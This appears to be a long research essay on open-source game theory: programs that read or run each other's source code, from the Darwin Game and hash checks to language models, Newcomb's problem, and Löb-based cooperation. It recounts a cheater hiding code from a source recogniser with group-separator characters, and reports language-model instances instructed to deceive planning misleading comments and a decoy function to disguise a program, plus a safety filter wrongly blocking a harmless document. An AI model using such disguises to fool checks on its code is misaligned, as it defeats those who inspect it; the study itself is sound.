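Glass calls a strategy *intensional* if it reacts to features of the opponent's text that don't affect behaviour, such as labels, style or agreed keywords. An *extensional* strategy ignores such features, which makes it close to a behaviour-only reader. But Glass counts two strategies as equivalent if they act the same way towards every strategy in a given pool and each of those strategies acts the same way towards both. A behaviour-only reader may still distinguish two such programs if they differ on inputs outside the pool.

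An agent can also read its own text. When participants discussed the rules before the contest, someone suggested passing each program its own source code so that entrants wouldn't have to write a quine. Others objected that this would change the game. Suppose someone encrypts a program and adds a few instructions that decrypt and run it. If the original was a quine, it still contains its old text and cannot detect the change. If the contest passes in the current text, the program can detect the change and act differently. Rewriting the agent's text could then affect the agent's own behaviour as well as its opponents'. The wrapper can avoid this by giving the original program its old text, but a simple edit would not. The organiser kept the original rule.

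### A recogniser that ignored part of the text

In 2020 a LessWrong user called lsusr ran *The Darwin Game*. In each match, two programs played 100 turns, and on each turn both named a whole number from 0 to 5. If the numbers added up to 5 or less, each program scored its own number; otherwise, neither scored. Two programs that took turns playing 2 and 3 would earn 250 points each. Programs that scored well took up a larger share of the population in the next round. Programs could read each other's source code, and the rules encouraged entrants to coordinate with other people.

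Ten entrants agreed to submit variants of CloneBot, a program designed by a user called Vanilla_cabs. Its code had a shared part and a free section, which each owner could write as they liked. Until round 90, the shared part made clones cooperate with one another and grow steadily greedier towards outsiders. After that, the free section took over. Eight of the ten entrants submitted genuine clones to the tournament, which had 54 programs in total.

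CloneBot therefore needed a looser test than Tennenholtz's. The clones had different free sections, so comparing whole texts would have made them treat one another as outsiders. But the test still had to cover all the code that determined how a clone behaved during the truce. The recogniser first tidied up the opponent's text by splitting it into lines, joining them again with standard line breaks and turning tabs into spaces. Then it checked two things:

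1. Everything before the free section had to match its own text.
2. Every later line had to begin with at least eight spaces.

Indentation determines which block a line of Python belongs to, so the second check was meant to keep the custom code inside the block reserved for it.

One of the ten, a user called Multicore, had joined in order to cheat. Multicore spent more than eight hours looking for a text that the recogniser and Python would divide into lines differently. One candidate, the form feed character, failed because the tidying step turned it into an ordinary line break. An obscure character called the group separator worked. Python's `splitlines()` function, which the recogniser used, ends a line at this character. The Python interpreter does not, at least inside a comment. Here is a cut-down version, in which `\x1d` stands for the group separator and `\n` for an ordinary line break:

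```
text = "# shared part\x1dreturn 2\nreturn 3"
```

| | First line | Second line | Third line |
|---|---|---|---|
| `splitlines()` | `# shared part` | `return 2` | `return 3` |
| Python interpreter | a comment that includes `return 2` | `return 3` | – |

A recogniser that checks for `return 2` on the second line accepts the program, but the program returns 3. Multicore used the same method to turn the rest of CloneBot's shared decision code into one long comment and run other code in its place. The resulting program, EarlyBirdMimicBot, passed as a clone and cooperated with the clones, but could use any strategy against other programs.

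The recogniser received EarlyBirdMimicBot's true source in full, then discarded a distinction that mattered to the interpreter. So "the same text, slightly patched" is not specific enough to define the counterfactual. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program that passes such a recogniser's test and cooperates would get a payoff of 2. If someone patches the program to defect, its payoff would be 1 if the recogniser detects the patch and 3 if group separators hide it. The counterfactual with the detected patch therefore favours cooperating, while the one with the hidden patch favours defecting.

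### How the Darwin Game ended

The first results, which showed the clones with more than half of the population by round 10, were wrong, and lsusr later marked them as such. *The Mutant Game*, which continues the faulty run as an alternate timeline, names two mistakes in the game engine. The engine gave each program its own previous move instead of its opponent's, and it always gave the round number as 0.

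The second mistake made the clones score unequally against each other. They decided which of them would start high and which low by combining the round number with a feature of their custom code, apparently its length. Because the round number never changed in the faulty run, the same clone came out ahead every time, and their meetings ended 300 to 200 instead of 250 each. It seems that a comment of the right length in the free section could have raised a clone's score from 200 to 300 without changing its strategy. Text-only rewriting would then have been worth 100 points per meeting, although nobody intended to reward the text.

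A second run was also unofficial, because *The Darwin Game* had left out one of the programs. EarlyBirdMimicBot won that run. According to lsusr, it had exhausted the clones before the truce expired. The concluding post of *The Darwin Game* reports that in the official run, MeasureBot led for the first 20 rounds, then EarlyBirdMimicBot overtook it in the next 20 and stayed ahead. The clones again died out before round 90, so the code in their free sections never ran.

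The false membership was only one of EarlyBirdMimicBot's advantages. The bot also gave way to stubborn attackers in the early rounds and kept cooperating with outsiders while the clones fought them. A single official run isn't enough to separate these effects.

EarlyBirdMimicBot also checked its opponents' source text before simulating them. Multicore worried about malicious code and let it simulate only programs with at most two opening parentheses, the number needed to define the two required functions. This turned out to be so strict that the bot simulated only two helper programs that friends had submitted on Multicore's behalf. A simple program that alternated between 2 and 3 failed because its author had put an optional pair of empty parentheses in the first line.

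Other entrants used similar shortcuts. RaterBot estimated how aggressive an opponent was by counting the 2s and 3s in its source, a count any opponent could have distorted by adding a comment. MeasureBot contained code to take over any program that simulated it. That code needed the word `globals`, which MeasureBot's author built from separate letters so that it would not appear in the source text.

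### What a hash check covers

Hash checks are the strictest readers in common use. A *cryptographic hash function* turns a text of any length into a short string called a *digest*. The widely used function SHA-256 produces digests of 256 bits. The same text always gives the same digest, and any edit gives an unrelated one. Adding a full stop to the end of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" changes the start of its SHA-256 digest from d7a8fbb3 to ef537f25. Different texts with the same digest must exist, since there are more texts than digests, but nobody knows a practical way to find two for SHA-256.

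Someone who has just a program's digest can only check whether the program is identical to one they already know. If it is unfamiliar, they cannot tell whether it cooperates, or even how long it is. A reader that stores an approved digest is therefore a comparer, with the same payoffs as the comparer above, but it needs much less space.

Digests, unlike full texts, are short enough for two programs P and Q to contain each other's. But nobody can compute P's digest until P contains Q's, and nobody can compute Q's until Q contains P's. In practice no one could find such a pair by trial and error. To recognise each other by hash, the programs still have to use the quine technique to construct each other's text, and then compute its digest.

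It is easy to overlook exactly what a hash covers. On the Ethereum blockchain, for example, programs called *smart contracts* hold money and call one another. Each contract has code, which normally never changes, and separate permanent storage, which the code can read and modify. An instruction called EXTCODEHASH gives one contract the hash of another's code. Ethereum Improvement Proposal 1052, which introduced the instruction, suggests using it to check whether a contract's code is on a list of permitted implementations. The hash does not cover the contract's storage or balance.

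Developers who want to be able to correct mistakes often use an *upgradeable proxy*, a short contract that handles every call by running the code of a second contract, the *implementation*, as if it were its own. The proxy keeps the implementation's address in its storage, and an administrator upgrades the contract by replacing that address. The proxy may then behave completely differently, even though its code, and therefore its digest, has not changed.

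Suppose such a proxy plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a contract that cooperates only with approved code. The opponent might check only the proxy, or it might also ask the proxy for the current address and check the code it finds there. The proxy's payoffs would be as follows:

| | Opponent checks the proxy's code only | Opponent checks the implementation too |
|---|---|---|
| Stored address leads to an approved program that cooperates | 2 | 2 |
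| Stored address leads to a program that defects | 3 | 1 |

The left-hand column contains the payoffs of output-only rewriting. "The opponent sees the same text, but the agent defects" was a strange supposition about the one-line program `return "C"`, since that text cannot output anything else. For the proxy, it is an ordinary possibility, because someone can store a different address. The proxy then defects while its digest remains correct, which contradicts no law of logic or arithmetic. Whenever an agent's action depends on data that a reader does not see, output-only rewriting has a literal meaning for that reader.

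The opponent in the right-hand column reads the address and the code behind it. The change in the action comes from a change in exactly those data, so it is wrong to change the action while holding fixed everything this opponent sees. The right counterfactual therefore depends on where the cause of the action is stored and which readers look there. Even the second check may be insufficient, because the implementation's behaviour can also depend on storage. The result of that check is also out of date as soon as the administrator upgrades again.

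Ethereum's *minimal proxy*, a standard design for making cheap copies of a contract, has the implementation's twenty-byte address written into its code. A minimal proxy that points to a different implementation therefore has a different digest, and a hash check catches the change. The check misses this change in proxies that store the address outside their code.

Hardware *enclaves* raise the same issue. Intel's SGX processors can run a program in a protected area of memory and prove to a remote party which program it is. As the enclave loads, the processor computes a SHA-256 digest, called MRENCLAVE, of the memory's initial contents, their positions and their access permissions. Messages, keys and configuration files that arrive after loading do not affect the digest, so a program that reads its instructions from a file can cooperate or defect with the same MRENCLAVE. The program can identify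 the file to the other party by putting a digest of it in the signed report, which has 64 bytes for the program's own use. SGX also reports a second value, MRSIGNER, which identifies the key that signed the enclave. Someone who checks only this value will accept any edit that the key's owner has signed.

### Language models as readers and writers of programs

Programs that read others through word searches and hashes are crude because until recently it was hard to write a program that could understand another. Language models can do so to some extent. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* tested them on 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The model read each program's source and predicted whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers also tested two altered versions of each program. In the masked version they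 removed the comments and the descriptive class names, and in the obfuscated version they replaced all names with meaningless strings. A reader that considered only behaviour would ignore these edits.

| Model, answering directly | Original | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 78.8% | 78.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder (32B) | 68.5% | 66.4% | 49.8% |

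The accuracy of the first three models hardly depended on the names, while Qwen 2.5 Coder's fell to about half. This is encouraging for the stronger models, though a model with similar accuracy in both versions could still get different programs wrong in each.

In a second experiment, instances of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. There were ten runs of ten rounds, and before each new round the model saw its opponent's previous program and could rewrite its own. The programs also received each other's current text during play, but they used it much less after the first round. GPT-4o, acting as judge, classified only 9.9% of the later programs as developed independently of the opponent's previous one. The models were therefore still responding to their opponents' code, but they read it themselves between rounds and submitted programs that read little during play.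 After the first round, an edit to a program's text would affect how the opponent's next program plays more than how its current one does.

Some instances had instructions to deceive when it helped. One of them studied an opponent whose code checked only whether its rival used "wrap-around", which the model called a meaningless flag. The model planned a program that would predict the opponent's next move while looking like a simple greedy player, with misleading comments and a decoy function that would never run. The finished program left out the comments and the decoy but kept the prediction step, under ordinary names. It didn't need a disguise against this opponent, whose check did not cover the prediction step.

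In the same paper's test of cooperation between similar programs, which used DeepSeek-V3, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves over ten runs of 20 rounds. After both had cooperated, they did so again in 305 of 306 cases. It is hard to say how much of this came from comparing code, because the prompt also recommended starting cooperatively and falling back on strategies such as tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout without reading each other's code. A better test would pair the programs with near-copies that defect.

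*RevengeBench* (2026) comes close to text-only rewriting. A language model writes programs to beat a fixed target program over five rounds of 30 games each. There are three conditions: the model gets no code, the target's real source, or a reconstruction that a model made by observing the target's behaviour. The target plays its original code in all three. Comparing the last two conditions measures the effect of changing the text the reader sees while the program it describes stays the same.

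Readers may also have only partial information about a program. Duclaux and colleagues extended their formal framework to this case and ran experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma. With greater transparency, equilibria could support more cooperation, and more cooperation survived when successful programs spread through a population.

The nine players in Glass are short English documents, not code, and each describes how to divide an endowment of 60. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the documents of a "dictator" and a recipient and decides whether the dictator shares equally or takes everything. The payoff from an amount *v* is ln(1 + v), so sharing gives each side ln 31, or about 3.43, and taking gives the dictator ln 61, or about 4.11. Every document plays every document, including a copy of itself, in both roles. Mirror, which shares with documents that would share with it, had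 the highest score, 59.05, and Selfish, which always takes, had the lowest, 40.43.

We can calculate from the published decisions what Mirror would have scored by always taking. Seven other documents share with Mirror. If the counterfactual changes only Mirror's decisions, including its decision towards its own copy, the seven still share, and Mirror's total rises to 61.04. If the counterfactual replaces Mirror's document with that of Selfish, only one of the seven still shares, and the total falls to 40.43. Glass argues for the second counterfactual. The language model computes the decision from the document, so a strategy that takes where Mirror shares is a different document, and the other players will treat it differently.

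That argument holds to the extent that the document determines the decision, which it does almost completely. When Glass had two other models judge the same 81 pairings, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the original decisions in 79 cases and Claude Fable 5 in 78. In the other cases, the same words led to a different action because a different model interpreted them. Like the address in a proxy's storage, the interpreter is outside the text that the other players read. Glass also describes this kind of reading as robust to paraphrase, but the models' agreement doesn't test that because all three judged identical documents. The results also call for some caution because Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity filter blocked eight pairings, all involving the same harmless document, and another model had to judge them.

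## A predictor that runs the text it has read

A reader that searches for words or computes a digest never finds out what a program does. The most direct way to find out is to run it. We can write Newcomb's problem so that the predictor receives the agent's source code as a string and runs it:

```
def world():
    text = source(agent)
    prediction = run(text)      # the predictor interprets the text
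    box_b = 1_000_000 if prediction == "one" else 0
    choice = agent()
    return box_b + (1_000 if choice == "two" else 0)
```

The function `run` carries out the instructions in a text and returns the result. The agent returns "one" to take only box B, or "two" to take box B and another box that always holds $1,000. The payoff depends on what the call site returns and on what the predictor's text does when it runs:

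| | Predictor runs a text that takes one box | Predictor runs a text that takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Call site returns "one" | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Call site returns "two" | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Suppose the counterfactual changes only the line `choice = agent()`. The predictor still runs the actual text *s*, so the contents of box B are the same whichever choice the agent considers. If *s* takes one box, the agent compares $1,000,000 with $1,001,000. If *s* takes both, the agent compares $0 with $1,000. Taking both boxes looks $1,000 better in either case.

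If the counterfactual rewrites both the call site and the text the predictor reads, the two behave the same way, so the agent compares 1,000,000 for taking one box with 1,000 for taking two. The replacement text's wording doesn't matter, because this predictor is a behaviour-only reader. Even a rule that always substitutes constant programs gives the right payoff for the agent's actual choice, though it failed to do so with the comparer.

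Text-only rewriting shows how much an agent would gain from a disguise. An agent that takes both boxes would gain $1,000,000 if the predictor received a one-boxing text in place of the agent's own. But the agent could gain nearly as much by taking one box without a disguise. A disguised two-boxer gets only $1,000 more than an undisguised one-boxer, so a designer should pay at most $1,000 for the disguise.

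Causal decision theory, which compares acts by their effects, recommends taking both boxes. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives the usual argument: the predictor has already filled box B or left it empty, and nothing the agent does now can change that. The argument is correct for some changes, such as a hardware fault that turned the agent's output from "one" into "two" after the prediction. The agent would then get $1,001,000. But *s* cannot arrange such a fault for itself. If the reasoning in *s* ends in "two", it also ends in "two" when the predictor runs it, and box B is empty.

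An agent that uses output-only rewriting won't discover this from its own results. It expects $1,000 from taking both boxes and gets $1,000. It also calculates that box B alone would have earned it nothing, but it never makes that choice, so it never sees evidence against the calculation.

People disagree much less about the designer's question. Before the 2013 contest, one participant reported asking a few people who would take both boxes what program they would write if the predictor could read it before filling the boxes. They said they would write one that takes a single box. Causal reasoning also supports this answer, because the choice of program comes before the prediction and affects it.

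### Running a quoted text is running the agent

In Slepnev's version of the problem, `world()` calls `agent()` twice. The version above replaces one of those calls with `run(source(agent))`. The quoted program `source(agent)` doesn't run by itself, but when `run` interprets it, it performs the same steps as `agent()` and returns the same value. Python also has to translate a function's text before it can carry out the instructions, so an ordinary function call isn't more direct in any way that matters.

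The predictor's line is therefore a call site, like the test run by the comparer's designer. If output-only rewriting also changes the result there, it gives 1,000,000 against 1,000 without changing any of the text.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend a theory of this kind, *functional decision theory*, in which an agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best consequences. They describe the predictor's accurate model of the agent as a kind of twin and compare the two with calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one calculator shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other will too, even if it is designed differently. An agent that imagines a different output should therefore imagine it wherever the same function runs. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish this from asking what would happen if the agent used a different decision process, a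 question closer to replacing the text.

The dependence doesn't have to be perfect. Yudkowsky and Soares's predictor is 99% accurate, so taking one box yields $990,000 on average and taking both yields $11,000. Taking one box is better whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

Some things accompany a choice without depending on it in this way. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. A world program for this problem would determine whether the agent has the lesion without reading or running the agent's text, so the risk of cancer stays the same under every kind of rewriting, and smoking adds $1,000. Changing the agent's output wherever the agent runs therefore favors taking one box in Newcomb's problem and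 smoking here, the choices Yudkowsky and Soares think a good theory should recommend.

As with Nesov's hidden duplicate, the difficulty is finding all the runs. The predictor might strip out the comments, translate the text into another language, or carry out a few instructions at a time between other tasks. Someone who looks only for the expression `run(s)` would miss all of these. Replacing the text avoids this search, because a predictor that strips, translates and runs the new text will get the new text's output. But replacing the text also affects readers that never run it, such as comparers and word searches.

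Filan, who interviewed Oesterheld for AXRP, ran into this problem when he tried to describe a program that checks whether its opponent would cooperate with "a version of me that defects". One could simulate a different program, or overwrite the place in memory where the opponent stores the result of running "me". Filan found the second method hacky and wasn't convinced it was right. Oesterheld replied that the counterfactual is easier to define in games where players can run each other's programs but cannot see the code. One can then replace the result of every call to the agent with the chosen action. Such games exclude programs that search for proofs about their opponent's code.

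### Programs that run each other

The predictor finishes only if the agent does. If the agent also ran the predictor to find out whether box B was full, each run would start another and neither would finish. The same thing happens in the Prisoner's Dilemma to a program that runs its opponent and copies the result:

```
def agent(me, other): return run(other, me)
```

Here `run(other, me)` is again the action the opponent takes when it reads the agent's text. This program works well against a constant program. It would also work if its designer had to submit it first and the other player then chose a reply. But two copies of it run each other forever.

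Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, fixes this with one extra line:

```
def agent(me, other):
    if random() < eps: return "C"
    return run(other, me)
```

With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it runs the opponent and copies the result. Oesterheld compares this *ε-grounded* program to tit-for-tat, which also starts by cooperating.

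When two such programs meet, each run stops the chain with probability ε. The chain continues past *k* runs with probability (1 − ε)^k, which approaches zero as *k* grows, so the programs halt with probability one. The average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, or nine if ε is 0.1. The last run returns C, and every earlier run copies it, so both programs always cooperate, however small ε is.

A smaller ε means a longer running time, which *A failed solution to open-source game theory* lists as one of the program's drawbacks. Oesterheld suggested to Filan that a compiler could avoid most of this time by recognising that the two programs will only keep calling each other, and drawing the length of the chain at random instead of running it.

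Now suppose the opponent is ε-grounded. A constant cooperator always meets cooperation and gets 2. A constant defector meets cooperation with probability ε and defection otherwise, so its average payoff is

3ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε.

Cooperating scores higher than defecting if the defector's average, 1 + 2ε, is less than 2, which means ε must be below one half. A program that cooperates with probability *p* averages 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p, which rises with *p* when ε is below that limit. A later note by Oesterheld gives the limit as 2/3, because it uses 3 for mutual cooperation and 4 for the lone defector. The defector's average is then 1 + 3ε, which must be below 3.

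The counterfactual payoffs have the same pattern as in Newcomb's problem:

| | Opponent runs a text that cooperates | Opponent runs a text that defects |
|---|---|---|
| Call site returns C | 2 | 2ε |
| Call site returns D | 3 | 1 + 2ε |

Let ε be 0.1. If only the agent's own call site changes, defecting looks better by 1 whichever move the opponent makes. If the opponent's run changes too, cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1.2. If the opponent's simulation always showed a defector cooperating, the defector would get 3, which is 1.8 more than it would get otherwise but only 1 more than a cooperator gets. The agent's program can't bring this about by defecting only in the real game, because it receives the same input in the simulation.

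The ε-grounded program is a big improvement on CliqueBot, which defected against a copy of itself that had an extra space. Two ε-grounded programs still cooperate if they differ in spacing or even in language, provided each can run the other. They can also use different values of ε, as long as neither value exceeds the limit and at least one is above zero. Oesterheld's later note proves that the ε-grounded program also cooperates with several programs that search for proofs about their opponents.

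### More than one opponent

With two opponents, the obvious extension is to run both of them unless the probability-ε line applies. Each run then starts two more, each of those starts another two, and the chain becomes a tree. Let *h* be the probability that a run finishes. It finishes if it stops at once or if both of its simulations finish, so

h = ε + (1 − ε)h².

The solutions are 1 and ε/(1 − ε). Cooper and colleagues prove that if ε is below one half, the programs halt with probability at most ε/(1 − ε). For ε = 0.1, this bound is one in nine.

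Their solution makes the random numbers part of each program's input. A program receives an endless list of numbers between 0 and 1 and finds the first one below ε. If that number is first on the list, the program acts at once. Otherwise it runs all the programs, including itself, on the same list with one or more entries removed from the front. The simulations stop when they reach the same number, so the tree of simulations has limited depth. The average running time can still be infinite, but most of the simulations are duplicates, so storing and reusing their results makes the average finite.

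A program can now simulate several earlier rounds and respond to all of them, like a player in a repeated game. If the programs share a public list of random numbers, they can achieve nearly everything that Tennenholtz's text comparisons can, as well as some things that those comparisons can't. Cooper and colleagues prove that equilibria exist for any average payoffs the players could reach by coordinating their choices, provided each player gets more than their minimax value. This includes payoffs of 1.5 each in the Battle of the Sexes, which Tennenholtz's players couldn't reach because they lacked a shared coin.

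With only private random numbers, simulation can do less than text comparison. In one of their examples, three pirates have 30 gold pieces, and each pirate cooperates, defects or hires a lawyer. If all three cooperate, they get 10 each. If one defects while the other two cooperate, the defector gets 14 and the others get nothing. If two hire a lawyer, all three get 9, whatever the third does. Comparing texts can keep all three cooperating, because two pirates who detect that the third has a different text can both hire a lawyer and limit the third to 9.

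Suppose instead that the pirates use programs of the new kind with private random numbers, and pirate 1 submits a program that defects with probability 3/4. The other two run it on their own numbers. Each sees a defection at most three quarters of the time, and one may see it when the other does not. Running it more times doesn't help, because pirate 1's program can base its choice on a number that stays the same in all of one pirate's simulations. Whatever punishment the others use, pirate 1 gets at least 10.65 on average, which is more than 10. Cooper and colleagues show that more general simulation-based programs can't sustain full cooperation in this game either, if programs aren't allowed to punish one another by running forever.

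Random numbers also affect which counterfactual is appropriate. Suppose a program defects if its private random number is below 0.1 and cooperates otherwise. It draws 0.5, so it cooperates. If it had drawn 0.05, it would have defected, but a reader that runs the text on a separate number would have made the same move as before. Output-only rewriting describes this change correctly because the number, like the address in a proxy's storage, is data the reader has no access to. But output-only rewriting gives the wrong answer if the question is what would have happened had the program defected for every number below 0.6, because a reader that runs that program will get defection more often.

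A program that only runs the texts it reads can still detect details of their wording. Suppose program A runs program B on a third text that checks B's spacing. If B is ε-grounded, it will usually run the third text on B's own code and copy the answer, so B's output depends on B's spacing and A can act on it. Cooper and colleagues rule out this trick in their definition of *simulationist* programs. These use the other programs' texts only by running them, and the inputs for those runs must be the submitted programs or other simulationist programs.

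The trick also makes two ε-grounded programs that differ only by a space behave differently on some inputs, because each passes its own text to the program it runs. So even a behaviour-only reader may treat them differently.

### A constant program and a patch for one input

Oesterheld's program runs the agent on the input that the agent really faces. The 2013 contest's announcement contained a sample entry that uses a different input:

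```
(lambda (x)
    (if (eq? ((eval x) '(lambda (y) 'C)) 'C) 'C 'D))
```

`eval` turns the opponent's text `x` into a function. The entry applies that function to the text of an unconditional cooperator, `(lambda (y) 'C)`, and cooperates if the result is C. It therefore treats each opponent as that opponent would treat an unconditional cooperator.

Let *s* be an agent that cooperates with both the sample entry and the unconditional cooperator. Its payoff is 2. To find out what it would have got by defecting, we could replace it with a constant defector, or patch it to defect against the sample entry and leave the rest alone.

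| Text that plays the sample entry | Its action towards an unconditional cooperator | Sample entry's move | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s*, which cooperates | C | C | 2 |
| Constant defector | D | D | 1 |
| *s* with a patch for this opponent | C | C | 3 |

Defection looks worse by 1 with the constant program and better by 1 with the patch. If *s* instead defects against both opponents, it gets 1. A constant cooperator would get 2, but a version of *s* patched to cooperate only with the sample entry would get 0. So in both cases, replacing the agent with constant programs favours cooperation, while patching it for one opponent favours defection.

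The patch gives the same payoffs as changing only the agent's own call site. The payoffs stay the same even if the run inside the sample entry counts as a call site, because that run shows what *s* does against a different opponent. Against Oesterheld's program, the constant defector and the patched copy both get 1 + 2ε, since the simulation uses the same input as the real game.

If a designer knew who the opponent was, they would submit the patched version and collect 3. This supports using the patch to work out what this agent would have got by defecting here. The constant program instead shows what would have happened if the agent had defected against everyone. That may still be the relevant counterfactual for an agent with a single rule that covers both opponents. If the rule cannot tell them apart, an agent that outputs D against the sample entry would also output D against the unconditional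 cooperator.

Designers are also often unsure which opponent they will meet. In Filan's interview, Oesterheld describes a player who chooses at random between an unconditional cooperator, a program that checks how opponents treat the unconditional cooperator, a program that checks how they treat the second program, and so on. If the player chooses only between the first two, and picks the unconditional cooperator with probability *p*, a text that defects against the unconditional cooperator gains 1 with probability *p*. With probability 1 − *p* it meets the checker, which defects against it, and it loses 2. Defecting against the unconditional cooperator therefore produces an expected gain only if *p* is above 2/3.

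When the agent's input is the text of an unconditional cooperator, defecting brings 3 instead of 2 if the game is real. But the agent receives the same input when a checker is testing it, and then its output determines the checker's move in a different game. The payoff table for the game the agent seems to be playing leaves out this effect.

### An old copy of the text

All the readers so far received the agent's current text. Soares and Fallenstein describe a case, the *retro-blackmail problem*, in which the reader has an old one. The agent is a wealthy AI system, and the events happen in this order:

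1. A researcher obtains a copy of the system's original source code.
2. The system learns of the situation and has an opportunity to modify itself.
3. The researcher uses the old copy to predict whether the system will give in to blackmail. The prediction takes the opportunity in step 2 into account. If the researcher is confident that the system will pay, they deploy a virus.
4. The virus will cost the system and the researcher $150 million each, unless the system pays the researcher $100 million.

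If the researcher is a perfect predictor, we can write the system's payoff in millions of dollars as follows:

```
def world():
    if run(old_text) == "pay":        # the researcher deploys the virus
        return -100 if agent() == "pay" else -150
    return 0
```

The function `agent()` represents the system after step 2, and `run(old_text)` includes whatever the original code would do with its chance to modify itself.

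| | Old text leads to payment | Old text leads to refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Current system would pay | −100 | 0 |
| Current system would refuse | −150 | 0 |

Rewriting only the current text keeps the comparison within one column. If the old text leads to payment, refusing costs an extra $50 million. If it leads to refusal, there is no blackmail, so the current text makes no difference. Being willing to pay is therefore never worse than refusing, and it is better when the old text leads to payment.

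After step 1, a causal reasoner believes it cannot affect the researcher's copy, so it concludes that a patch that makes it refuse could only hurt. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that a system certain that its simulated copy will avoid the patch would even pay $49 million to avoid it as well. It would then pay the researcher another $100 million, for a total loss of $149 million. It could have avoided the entire loss by being the kind of system that accepts the patch.

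Changing only the old text shows what a system would gain from a disguise. A system that would pay saves $100 million if the researcher holds a text that leads to refusal. A disguised payer and an honest refuser both end up with zero, so the disguise has no advantage over honest refusal. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, a disguised two-boxer did slightly better than an honest one-boxer.

Rewriting both texts gives −100 for paying and 0 for refusing, which favors refusal. But we need a reason to change a file that the agent can no longer touch. We can't justify the change by saying the two texts are identical, because they differ as soon as the system modifies itself. The fact that the researcher has stored the file isn't enough either, since we left the comparer's stored text unchanged when we rewrote the agent's.

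When the researcher runs the old text, that run includes the decision whether to accept the patch, which the system makes by the same calculation in step 2. Soares and Fallenstein want a decision theory to reason that if the system modifies itself, so does the instance the researcher is examining, and the blackmail never happens. Changing the decision in both places gives 0 for accepting the patch and −100 for rejecting it, and nobody has to edit the researcher's file.

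By the same reasoning, the old copy should sometimes stay as it is. Suppose that after the theft an outside programmer patches the system to refuse, and the original code plays no part in that decision. The researcher, unaware of the patch, runs the old copy, which leads to payment. The virus arrives, and the patched system loses $150 million instead of $100 million. The researcher's prediction does not involve running the programmer's decision, so the programmer should treat the prediction as fixed and leave the system willing to pay.

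Refusing can be the better policy even if the researcher's predictions are imperfect. If the researcher mistakenly blackmails a refusing system with probability *d*, refusing costs $150 million times *d* on average, which is less than the $100 million a paying system loses for certain as long as *d* is below 2/3. The researcher gains $100 million from a payment and loses $150 million from a refusal, so even a risk-neutral researcher would need to be more than 60% sure of payment. Soares and Fallenstein assume a very cautious one.

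Refusing is hardest to justify if the system sees that the virus is already there, because paying would then seem to save $50 million. But the researcher predicts the system's behaviour by working out what it would do on seeing the virus, so the system observes the same thing in the prediction as in reality. Soares and Fallenstein say that a system which refuses acts as if it could not tell whether it is in the prediction or in reality. If it is in the prediction, refusing prevents the blackmail.

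A causal reasoner would accept the patch if the offer came before the theft, because the researcher would then steal the patched version. Soares and Fallenstein find that such a reasoner will prepare for predictions based on future copies of its code, but not for predictions based on copies someone already has. Anyone who kept the original source code could therefore still blackmail it, however often it had improved itself since.

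## Opponents that search for proofs about the text

A program can find out what another program does without running it, by looking for a proof. Here is an opponent that works this way:

```
def agent(me, other):
    claim = "run(" + quote(other) + ", " + quote(me) + ") == 'C'"
    return "C" if provable(claim, k) else "D"
```

The formula `claim` states that the opponent cooperates with this program. It contains the opponent's entire text, which the function `quote` puts in quotation marks. The function `provable` goes through every string of up to *k* characters and mechanically checks whether any of them is a valid proof of `claim`.

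Critch and colleagues call this program DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", and Duclaux and colleagues call it *DupocBot*. It is the bounded form of *FairBot*, which *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* introduced. FairBot cooperates if a proof of any length exists in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, that its opponent cooperates with it. These axioms can describe programs because any text can be encoded as a number. No program can decide whether any given statement has a proof, so FairBot is not a program in the usual sense. The paper therefore treats its agents as formulas of arithmetic, and an agent's "source code" is the number that encodes its formula.

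Against a constant cooperator, the claim follows from a single line of code, so DupocBot finds a proof if *k* is large enough, and both players get 2. Against a constant defector, the claim is false, so no proof exists, and both get 1.

### How two such programs come to cooperate

Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if *k* is large enough. Each copy cooperates only if it proves that the other will, which looks like an endless regress that no proof of limited length could contain. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, around 95% predicted that the search would run out and the program would defect.

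The reason is *Löb's theorem*, a result in logic from 1955. Let *S* be a formal system that includes Peano Arithmetic, and let φ be any statement that *S* can express. The theorem says:

If *S* proves "if φ has a proof in *S*, then φ", then *S* proves φ.

According to the theorem, *S* can prove the conditional only when it can also prove φ, even though the conditional means only that a proof of φ can be trusted. If φ is "0 = 1", the conditional means that *S* has no proof of 0 = 1, or equivalently that *S* is consistent. If *S* could prove this, it could also prove 0 = 1. So a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

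*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the argument for two differently written FairBots, so it does not depend on their being copies. The result for FairBot against itself goes back to an unpublished draft by Slepnev. Let A be "the first program cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first".

1. The first program cooperates if B has a proof, and the second cooperates if A has one. *S* can prove both facts by examining the programs' texts.
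2. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can extract a proof of A and a proof of B. So *S* proves that if "A and B" has a proof, then A and B are both true.
3. By Löb's theorem, *S* proves "A and B".
4. Each program therefore finds the proof it is looking for, and both cooperate.

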